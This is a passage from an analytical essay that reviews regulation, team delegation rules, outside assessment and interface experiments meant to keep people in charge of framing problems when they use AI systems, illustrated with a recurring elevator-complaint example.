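The Act may also exempt some systems that frame problems for people. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can declare that a system is not high-risk if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents into predefined categories. The Commission's guidelines would also let a separate component stay outside the high-risk class if its function is strictly preparatory and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Much framing happens during preparation, and the requirement not to contribute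 to that purpose should keep the clearest cases in the high-risk class. Other cases may be harder to recognise, because a list of categories can look neutral even when it determines what the decision-maker sees.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises Article 14, arguing that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning about overreliance on the screen, but it can't give an official another week to read the replies or stop a manager from rewarding staff for approving the system's output quickly.

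Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I
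- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities use and that were on the market or in service before the rules applied.

Other high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the tool's design did not change significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management.

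### Delegation rules for teams

Until the law applies, and in all the cases it won't reach, organisations need rules of their own. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a detailed set for teams that use AI in their daily work. Every AI output must have a named human owner before it informs a decision or leaves the team. The team also keeps a register of what it has delegated, and rates each task on four scales:

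- how well defined the task is
- how easily someone can verify the result
- how serious an error would be
- how well the AI system has done this type of task before.

The ratings lead to one of four tiers. In Tier 1, a person does the work and AI assists. In Tier 2, AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. In Tier 3, people check only a sample, starting at 20% if they have no earlier data. In Tier 4, the system works alone within set limits, and people monitor those limits and audit occasionally.

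Bara recommends moving tasks up the tiers slowly, with at least three work cycles before a task moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4. After a critical error, the task moves down immediately, and any team member can trigger this without approval. A system starts as "unproven" on each new type of task, no matter how good it is at others. This rule suits framing well because models improve unevenly.

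Defining a problem usually scores low on the first two scales, because the task is vague and the answer is hard to verify. HAIF then allows only Tier 1, or no AI at all if an error would be serious. The ban seems too strict. It would have kept AI out of a committee on cockpit doors, where Fischer thought a model might have helped by mentioning pilots' mental health. A suggestion that people are free to reject carries less risk than a decision, even allowing for anchoring. In such cases, it would make more sense to let the system propose frames and leave the choice to people.

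Tier 1 has the opposite weakness, because it requires no separate review. HAIF assumes that a person who does the work will check it along the way. Bara admits that this fits badly when someone develops a strategy with an AI system over 40 turns of conversation, and suggests three habits for such sessions:

- Every 25 to 30 minutes, or after a change of direction, explain in your own words and without AI what you have decided and why.
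- Note each change of direction that the AI system suggested, and at the end consider whether you accepted it on its merits.
- Before finishing, name the three strongest arguments against your conclusion without help.

The note of changes is probably the most useful for framing, because it records where the frame came from. The other two could miss a bad frame. A landlord who has accepted that the problem is speed can explain the decision fluently and name three good arguments against a new motor without thinking about boredom.

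The named owner could also become a moral crumple zone. Bara says that at the higher tiers the owner need not review every output but still accepts accountability for it, because if a process is accountable instead of a person, nobody has enough incentive to keep checking properly. That is a fair point, and HAIF partly protects the owner by requiring teams to set aside time for review and to change the plan if they can't. But a team under pressure may still name an owner without giving them time to review, and Bara accepts that some teams will ignore the rules when deadlines are tight. HAIF has not been field-tested. Bara illustrates it with an invented team of six and describes the thresholds as estimates.

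### Scoring the formulation from outside

A team that has adopted a frame may not be the best judge of it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a process in which outside assessors interview the people involved in an AI system and score each stage of its development. One score covers problem formulation, which the paper defines as translating a business need into technical choices.

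| Score | How the team formulated the problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | It did not deliberately consider how to translate the business problem into a technical one. |
| 2. Basic | It considered a few ways, in little depth. |
| 3. Intermediate | It considered enough ways, in some depth, but did too little preliminary work to understand what each would lead to. |
| 4. Industry-leading | It considered enough ways in great depth, and did preliminary work on their implications before choosing. |

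A second score measures whether the resulting formulation is good and supported by evidence. CarCorp could plausibly get a 2 or 3 for its process, since its staff considered matching borrowers to dealers, predicting score ranges and using a cutoff of 500. It would do worse on the score for involving the people concerned, because it apparently never consulted any borrowers.

Another score covers the alternatives to using AI, and assessors can ask leaders which ones they considered. In the elevator example, that question could lead someone to suggest the mirrors. The question prompts reframing better than anything in Article 14 because it leaves open whether the whole project is a mistake.

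The process also assigns roles. Leaders set the organisation's goals, and "designers", who include product managers and subject experts, oversee the reframing of those goals as a technical problem. A responsibility matrix lists six groups, from leaders to affected communities, against the stages of development. Kim and colleagues leave its cells blank because the right division may differ between systems. That is reasonable, but each organisation still has to decide how much say affected people should have. The interview questions for affected people don't help much with this decision, because they cover how the model might affect them and how they can give input, but not whether it addresses the right problem.

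Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had built it partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. Nobody had consulted its intended users properly, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never put it into use. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people, none of whom represented people who needed housing.

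The first case supports their advice to assess a project early, ideally while people are still deciding what problem it should solve. An assessor who had asked the users then might have saved the firm the cost of building the tool. But both assessments looked back at work already done, so they don't show that an early one would have changed anyone's mind. The researchers also collected no data on how the systems performed, so the scores for results are largely untested.

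Six experts in auditing and governance thought the process was sound and usable, but companies may be reluctant to accept it. One of the six, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

### Does accountability make people more careful?

Named owners and outside assessors can improve a frame only if people think harder when they know they will have to answer for it. The best-known experiment on this is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They could err by missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, or by following the aid's advice when more reliable instruments contradicted it.

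The researchers varied what participants were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. This suggests that organisations should choose carefully what they hold people accountable for. For example, an official who is accountable for how many consultation replies get processed in a day has little reason to question the themes.

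The results with professional pilots were less clear. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they were accountable made little difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, formally naming someone as responsible may do little to change how carefully experienced staff work, whether or not they already take their work seriously.

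Both studies used tasks in which the instruments could show that the aid was wrong. No instrument can show that a landlord's frame is wrong, so nobody can hold the landlord accountable for its accuracy in the same way. The landlord could answer for the outcome, such as the number of complaints by spring, but a poor frame can still produce a modest improvement, or a good one can fail because the mirrors arrived late.

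Research on accountability in general suggests a better approach. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know and who is interested in how they decide rather than in a specific outcome. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it.

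If a building manager has to justify a problem definition to a landlord who already wants a new motor, the manager will therefore probably conclude that the problem is speed. The manager would have more reason to look for other definitions if the landlord didn't mention the motor and asked the manager to explain, before any money was spent, which definitions they had compared, which tenants they had consulted and why they had rejected each alternative.

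## Which designs keep people involved in framing, and do they work?

A building manager who has to explain which problem definitions they compared needs a way of working that produces more than one. Researchers have proposed designs that change who writes first, make people stop and think, change what the AI system shows, reward people differently, or give an agent a better brief. They have tested most of these on essays, forecasts and fact-checking, where good work is easier to recognize. Some improve people's decisions in such tasks, but there is little or no evidence yet that any leads to better problem definitions. Shin and colleagues tested a structured process directly on frames, and it took longer without improving them.

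### Writing one's own frame first

In the simplest design, people write down what they think the problem is before they see anything from an AI system. This should weaken anchoring, since AI summaries influenced shoppers about twice as much when they came before the reviews. People can also compare the system's answer with what they wrote.

Writing a frame can be quick. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment on product ideas for students, limited people's first idea to 15 words. A landlord could state a frame just as briefly: "Tenants are bored while they wait, because the lobby gives them nothing to do." The experiment doesn't show whether writing first helps, because everyone had the same limit.

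In many companies the order is reversed, with AI producing a large set of options and people choosing among them. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) questions this order using a simulation in which a human and a machine take turns at a chain of yes-or-no decisions. Whoever goes second inherits some of the first one's decisions. Each new decision depends on an average of earlier ones, so a good or bad start tends to persist. The simulated human gives more weight to recent decisions, while the machine weights all the decisions in its memory equally.

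When the machine went first, it produced more than 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human used. When a high-performing human went first, the machine built on the human's work, and the average result was better than the best result when the machine went first. But when the human started badly, the machine kept the mistakes, and a machine that ignored the human's work and searched at random did better.

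That condition matters a great deal for framing. A landlord who first writes "the elevator is too slow" and then gives that sentence to a chatbot may get a response that develops the idea well but addresses the wrong problem. Writing first protects the landlord from adopting the model's frame, but it doesn't correct a mistaken frame the landlord already has.

Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the idea on real data by predicting how share prices react to merger announcements. They used 33,860 deals, fitting their models to the half from 2008 to 2013 and testing them on the half from 2014 to 2020. The table compares each approach with a simple forecast, the average of past reactions.

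| Approach | What the model could use | Result against the simple forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert first | Three factors at a time, from five suggested by merger theory, plus their interactions | 0.17% worse |
| Machine first, then a filter | All seven available factors and 21 interactions, which a filter then cut down | 0.19% worse |
| No expert and no filter | The full model, with 99 parameters | 0.28% worse |

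Nine of the ten expert-first models did better than the filtered machine-first model, and three of those differences were statistically significant. The approaches ranked in the order the simulation predicted, but the gap between the first two was tiny, and every model did worse than the simple forecast.

The experiment also involved no experts or managers making decisions as they would at work. The expert input was a list of factors from merger theory. In place of a person, the experiment used LASSO, a statistical method that drops factors that add little to a prediction, to filter the machine's output. A real manager might filter better or worse. All the models predicted the same quantity, so the experiment tested only who should choose the factors, which is one part of framing.

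Forming a view before seeing an answer might also help people learn something lasting. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 552 US adults to one of three ways of practising on ten health claims. The answer-first group saw an AI assistant's verdict straight away. The evidence-first group saw the evidence and recorded their own judgement before the verdict appeared. A third group practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but without AI.

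The evidence-first group did not do detectably better than the answer-first group. Its odds of a correct judgement were 0.791 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.624 to 1.002. If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time, with a plausible range of 59% to 70%. The estimate slightly favors the answer-first method. A separate test for equivalence was inconclusive, so the result doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good.

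The assistant in this study was always right, so there were no bad answers for an early judgement to protect people from. The result is a reason not to promise that writing first will make people better at framing later, but it is much weaker evidence about whether writing first helps them with their current problem.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they can continue. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021, including a delay before the AI system's suggestion and a button people had to press to get it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises the lesson as a trade-off: making people decide before they saw the recommendation reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this.

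Asking for a reason is a more recent form of friction, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) worked with students on a data science course who had each written a short study proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave every student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted what a result would mean, and proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

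The researchers randomly assigned 129 students to accept or reject each suggestion either with or without writing a brief reason. Students who gave reasons accepted an average of 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions (41%), compared with 2.6 (65%) for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, which was not a significant difference.

Making eight separate decisions was apparently not enough to make students more selective. Of those who did this without giving reasons, 31% accepted every suggestion, compared with 32% of those who had the option of accepting all the suggestions at once. Among students who gave written reasons, 16% accepted everything. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without.

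Many of the reasons were thin, such as "it's reasonable". Students also rejected bad suggestions for doubtful reasons. Of those who turned down the dubious theory, only 14 mentioned a factual error, while 18 said only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. This habit could do harm in framing. A landlord who thinks the problem is a slow elevator might reject "the tenants are bored" because it doesn't fit that view. He would have written a reason, but he would be using the old frame to dismiss the new one.

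Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the task. Asking students for a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong, although general suspicion should have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too. Half the suggestions were flawed, which is far more than a student would normally see.

Kocaballi and colleagues also tested friction that prompts thought less directly. They gave their six designers ideas from the same model in four forms: normally, with every second word hidden, one word at a time, and as a cryptic metaphor. Each designer had seven minutes per task and saw the forms in that order, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the friction from those of practice or tiredness. Hiding words also makes good and bad frames equally hard to read.

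Checks may not need to be compulsory. Trattner, Liao and Sundar (2026) found that people trusted a misleading assistant less when its interface gave them checks to carry out, and some of the checks tested were voluntary. The finding concerns people's trust at the time, and lower trust helps only if people distrust the answers that are wrong.

### Changing what the AI system shows

An AI system could offer several rival frames instead of the one it offers now. The landlord would then have to choose, and would at least know there was a choice. No trial seems to have compared offering one frame with offering several and measured the quality of people's final definitions. In the experiment by Shin and colleagues, GPT-4o offered designers alternatives, but no participants worked with a single AI frame for comparison.

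Rival frames help only if they differ in more than wording. A useful test is to ask what the landlord would do differently under each frame and whose complaint each would leave unanswered. More frames also take longer to read and make the choice harder. Even the experienced quiz players struggled at first when their two AI agents disagreed.

Asking people to examine a plan's assumptions has better support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) covers 214 people who did writing tasks with AI and reviewed the system's plan for each request. Of the designs compared, the one focused on assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. However, participants thought a "what if" version was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking users would probably choose the less effective one.

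This is probably the most relevant of the tests on other tasks, because a plan shows how the system has understood a request. In the elevator case, the plan might include "this assumes that tenants would stop complaining if the wait were shorter", which the landlord could check by talking to a few tenants. But the design depends on the system listing the assumption that matters, and the research agents in the clarification experiments often showed no sign of noticing what a request had left out.

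A system could also ask questions and leave people to answer them. *Partnering with Generative AI* includes a question mode as well as a suggestion mode, but the task was developing product ideas. For framing, much would depend on how the questions are worded. "What do people do while they wait?" could lead to mirrors, whereas "What is an acceptable waiting time?" assumes the problem is speed. Questions also take time to answer, and in earlier tests with software tasks, asking more of them often brought little or no improvement.

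The most ambitious proposal lets people edit the system's reasoning. DesignerlyLoop, a tool by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), turns a designer's written brief into a diagram of steps. The designer can open any step, type a goal and get a chain of reasoning from GPT-4o, then delete, reword or reorder its parts. In the paper's example, the tool draws up layout and navigation steps for a young children's storytelling app, and a designer called Lin adds a missing step on using several senses.

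Twenty professional designers used DesignerlyLoop for one 30-minute task and a simpler version for another. The simpler version had the same model and kind of diagram, but no editable reasoning. Experts rated the designs from the full version as more useful (*p* = 0.004) and better overall (*p* = 0.006). The difference in novelty was not quite significant (*p* = 0.058). Designers also rated the full version as more usable (77.6 out of 100, compared with 69).

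These results are more encouraging than those of the reframing experiment, partly because both experts and users preferred the outcome. But the designers chose from six problems that the researchers had written, and the experts rated finished concepts, which may be good even if the problem was poorly framed. The simpler version also lacked the tools for stating intentions, so the benefit may have come from those tools. Some designers found the full version confusing, and one complained of "too many parallel and dispersion points".

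DesignerlyLoop also draws the first diagram itself. One designer said it gave them "directions I hadn't thought of before", which could mean that it widened their view or anchored them. Starting with the designer's own diagram would be closer to the human-first approach and easy to test.

Seeing an AI system's reasoning can also lead people to trust it more and use less of what only they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found this in a hiring experiment in which participants watched the reasoning appear word by word before they decided on a candidate. A landlord may similarly follow a clear chain of reasoning about motors and forget to mention that the complaints began when the café in the lobby closed. Letting people edit the reasoning might prevent this by giving them a place to add what they know, but the two experiments differ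 too much to show whether it does.

### Changing rewards and warnings

People may accept the first frame they see because they gain nothing by looking for another. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) varied what people could earn a bonus for. In one study, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants could use an AI assistant. Half could earn a bonus for being more original than other participants, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

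Among people who used AI for the sales pitch, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality on six of seven measures of meaning and style. They also kept less of the AI's text, which made up a median of 67% of their final pitches, compared with 87% for people rewarded for quality. The results for the stories pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

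The story writers who competed on originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a comparable gain in variety. In both studies, originality came with somewhat lower technical quality. Competition may explain part of the incentive's effect, because only the most original writers could win the originality bonus, whereas everyone who met the quality standard received the quality bonus.

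Rewarding originality would be a risky way to improve framing. Boredom is a good frame for the landlord's problem even if many other landlords have already thought of it. Rewarding people for finding evidence against the current frame might work better, but Jo and Raghavan didn't test that.

One design warns people about a model's values before they use it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts while GPT-4o suggested continuations. Before writing, some of them saw charts of how the model had answered 15 questions about topics such as family, trust and religion.

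In the group that saw the charts at the start, 23.8% of the final text came from AI, compared with 36.4% in the group that saw no charts. The abstract gives an average reduction of 20%, but that figure combines three groups, and only the group that saw the charts at the start differed significantly from the group without charts. Having people compare the model's values with their own did not significantly reduce their reliance on AI, though the researchers had expected it to help most.

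The timing of the questions about people's own values could also account for some of the effect. The group without charts answered them before writing, while the successful group answered them afterwards. Another group answered the questions first and then saw the charts. It differed from the group without charts only in seeing the charts, and its reliance was not significantly lower.

Most of the model's suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so the charts may have acted as a general reminder that its suggestions can favour some values over others. A landlord might benefit from a more specific notice, such as "this system tends to suggest technical repairs and seldom mentions the people waiting", but someone would first have to establish that this was true. Gao and colleagues also measured how much AI text people used and how similar their essays were, which doesn't show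 whether their writing was any better.

### Giving an agent a better brief

The designs so far concern a person reading what an AI system has produced. When people delegate work to an agent, they also have to get their frame across to it. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, adapts an older idea from software engineering, Michael Jackson's "problem frames", which can be written as:

*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

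Here *R* is the requirement, meaning what should become true in the world. *S* is the specification, meaning what the machine does, and *K* is knowledge about the world. The formula means that *S* and *K* together guarantee *R*. In Park's elevator example, sending a control signal belongs to *S*, and the elevator arriving safely at the right floor is *R*. The signal achieves this only if the motor, cables and doors behave as assumed in *K*.

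An agent makes this harder because requests are vague and its behaviour is not fully predictable. Park therefore proposes a written job description that covers the agent's mission, the systems it may use, the limits of its authority, the documents it should consult and the evidence that will count as success. The agent uses this material to fill in missing details of the request, then acts. Someone or something verifies the result, and the findings inform the next round. Verification includes checking what happened and whether it was what the person wanted. Park adds the sensible rule that the agent must not approve its own work.

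Park claims that the loop brings an agent steadily closer to meeting the requirement. That would depend on accurate checks and a fixed requirement. The two case studies, on business travel and industrial equipment, are conceptual, so there are no figures for how well such agents perform. The approach should help an agent stay within a frame, but it leaves the choice of *R* to people. If *R* is an average wait below thirty seconds, the agent can meet it while the tenants keep complaining. A person could notice this at the confirmation step if someone asks them about the tenants as well as the waiting time.

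Lumbroso proposes giving the agent the reason for a task along with the task. An agent that knows only the instruction can't tell which departures from it would serve its purpose and which would undermine that purpose. For example, when the text in an app was too small, Lumbroso asked for larger text and told the agents that people would have one second to take in the screen, so it had to be readable at a glance. The agents could then apply that reason to later choices.

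The evidence consists mainly of three episodes from Lumbroso's own work, with no comparison against plain instructions. In one, Lumbroso used one sentence to describe a problem with some lecture slides, and three minutes later an AI system had built a navigation strip that solved it. The others concern a mobile app and the initial design of a software project. Lumbroso acknowledges that a skilled user with a capable model might have done just as well with any kind of brief, and that the quick result with the slides also relied on detailed notes the system already had.

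Lumbroso cites a review of 23 experiments in which giving people a reason for a request improved their engagement and performance, but only as a parallel to giving agents reasons. A fair test for agents would give the same model the same tasks with and without reasons, and include some tasks where following the instruction literally would defeat its purpose.

Lumbroso also proposes recording each decision in five parts: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and a "falsifier", which is the evidence or change that would reverse the choice. A second reader can then imagine a change in conditions and use the record to predict whether the decision would change too. If an agent made the decision, someone can rerun the agent under the new conditions and compare its decision with the prediction. Lumbroso works through an illustrative case but reports no trial of the method.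 For framing, the falsifier is the most useful part, because it requires people to decide in advance what would persuade them that they have the wrong problem.

### From a vague complaint to an agreed definition

The procedure in the table combines several of these ideas for the elevator. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step on problem frames. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Who writes | What the AI system sees | What goes on record | Evidence |
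|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First frames | The landlord, the manager and two tenants, separately | Nothing | Each person's frame | Tested only on other tasks |
| 2. Facts | The manager | Nothing | Waiting times and complaints | Untested |
| 3. Rival frames | The AI system | The facts, but not the first frames | Three frames | Tested, with no detectable improvement |
| 4. Assumptions | The AI system | The same | What each frame takes for granted | Tested only on other tasks |
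| 5. Reasons | Each person | Nothing new | Why they accept or reject each frame | Tested only on other tasks |
| 6. Definition | The manager, for approval by someone with the authority to give it | The draft | Options, choice, rationale, confidence and falsifier | Untested |
| 7. Brief | The manager | The definition, its purpose and the agent's limits | The brief | Untested, apart from self-reported episodes |
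| 8. Reframing | Anyone who sees that the falsifier has come true | New complaints | What changed, and the new frames | Untested |

Suppose forty complaints arrive in January. Before the landlord shows them to a chatbot, the landlord, the manager and two tenants each write what they think the problem is in 15 words or fewer, without seeing one another's answers. The landlord writes that the elevator is too slow, and the manager writes that everyone arrives at nine. One tenant writes that there is nothing to do in the lobby. The other, who uses a wheelchair and lives on the sixth floor, writes that a breakdown leaves no way to get home.

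The manager then spends two mornings and two afternoons in the lobby with a stopwatch. The wait averages 70 seconds in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, but people complain about the afternoons just as often.

The AI system contributes only at this point. It gets the complaints and the waiting times, but not the four sentences, because a model given the landlord's frame may just develop it. The manager asks for three frames that would lead to different actions, and for the main assumption behind each. The system suggests that the motor is worn out, that too many people arrive at once, and that tenants can't tell how long they will have to wait. The third is new to everyone, but the system has missed the boredom and the wheelchair user's problem, which are on record only because people wrote first.

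Everyone now accepts or rejects each frame in writing. To discourage empty reasons, each one has to mention a complaint, a measurement or something that the group could check. (This rule is an untested addition to the method that Tao and colleagues used.) The group rejects the motor and the morning rush, because neither explains the complaints about the afternoon. The manager drafts a definition:

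> The wait is tedious and unpredictable, and some tenants have no other way upstairs. By 1 May, complaints should fall from 40 a month to 20, and tenants who can't use the stairs should get help within 15 minutes of a breakdown.

The group records moderate confidence in its definition and would count it as wrong if more than half of the remaining complaints came from people who were late for work. The AI system then contributes a second time, by listing any January complaints that the definition wouldn't address. It finds three about noisy doors at night, which the group notes and leaves for later. The system is less likely to anchor the group at this stage because the group has already made its choice.

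The landlord puts up mirrors and asks an agent to plan a display of waiting times. The brief includes the purpose, which is to let people decide whether to wait or take the stairs. An agent that knows this might point out that a screen in the lobby doesn't help someone waiting on the fourth floor. An agent told only to plan a lobby screen would have less reason to mention the problem.

The procedure takes several hours of people's time, most of it in the lobby, so it makes more sense before buying a $200,000 motor than before hanging a mirror.

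A design also has to let people revise their framing, because framing usually continues after a project begins. Shukla and Parsons (2025), in *Identifying Framing Practices in Visualization Design Through Practitioner Reflections*, studied podcasts and book chapters in which more than 80 professional designers discussed their work, and found that the designers framed and reframed throughout their projects. The study describes what designers do, so it can't show that a written trigger for reframing would help them reframe sooner.

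In April the building has 22 complaints, close to the target, and anyone writing a monthly report would probably call the project a success. But 14 of the 22, more than half, come from people who were late for work, so the group has to reopen the problem. The manager's January statement that everyone arrives at nine is still on file, with the group's reasons for rejecting it.
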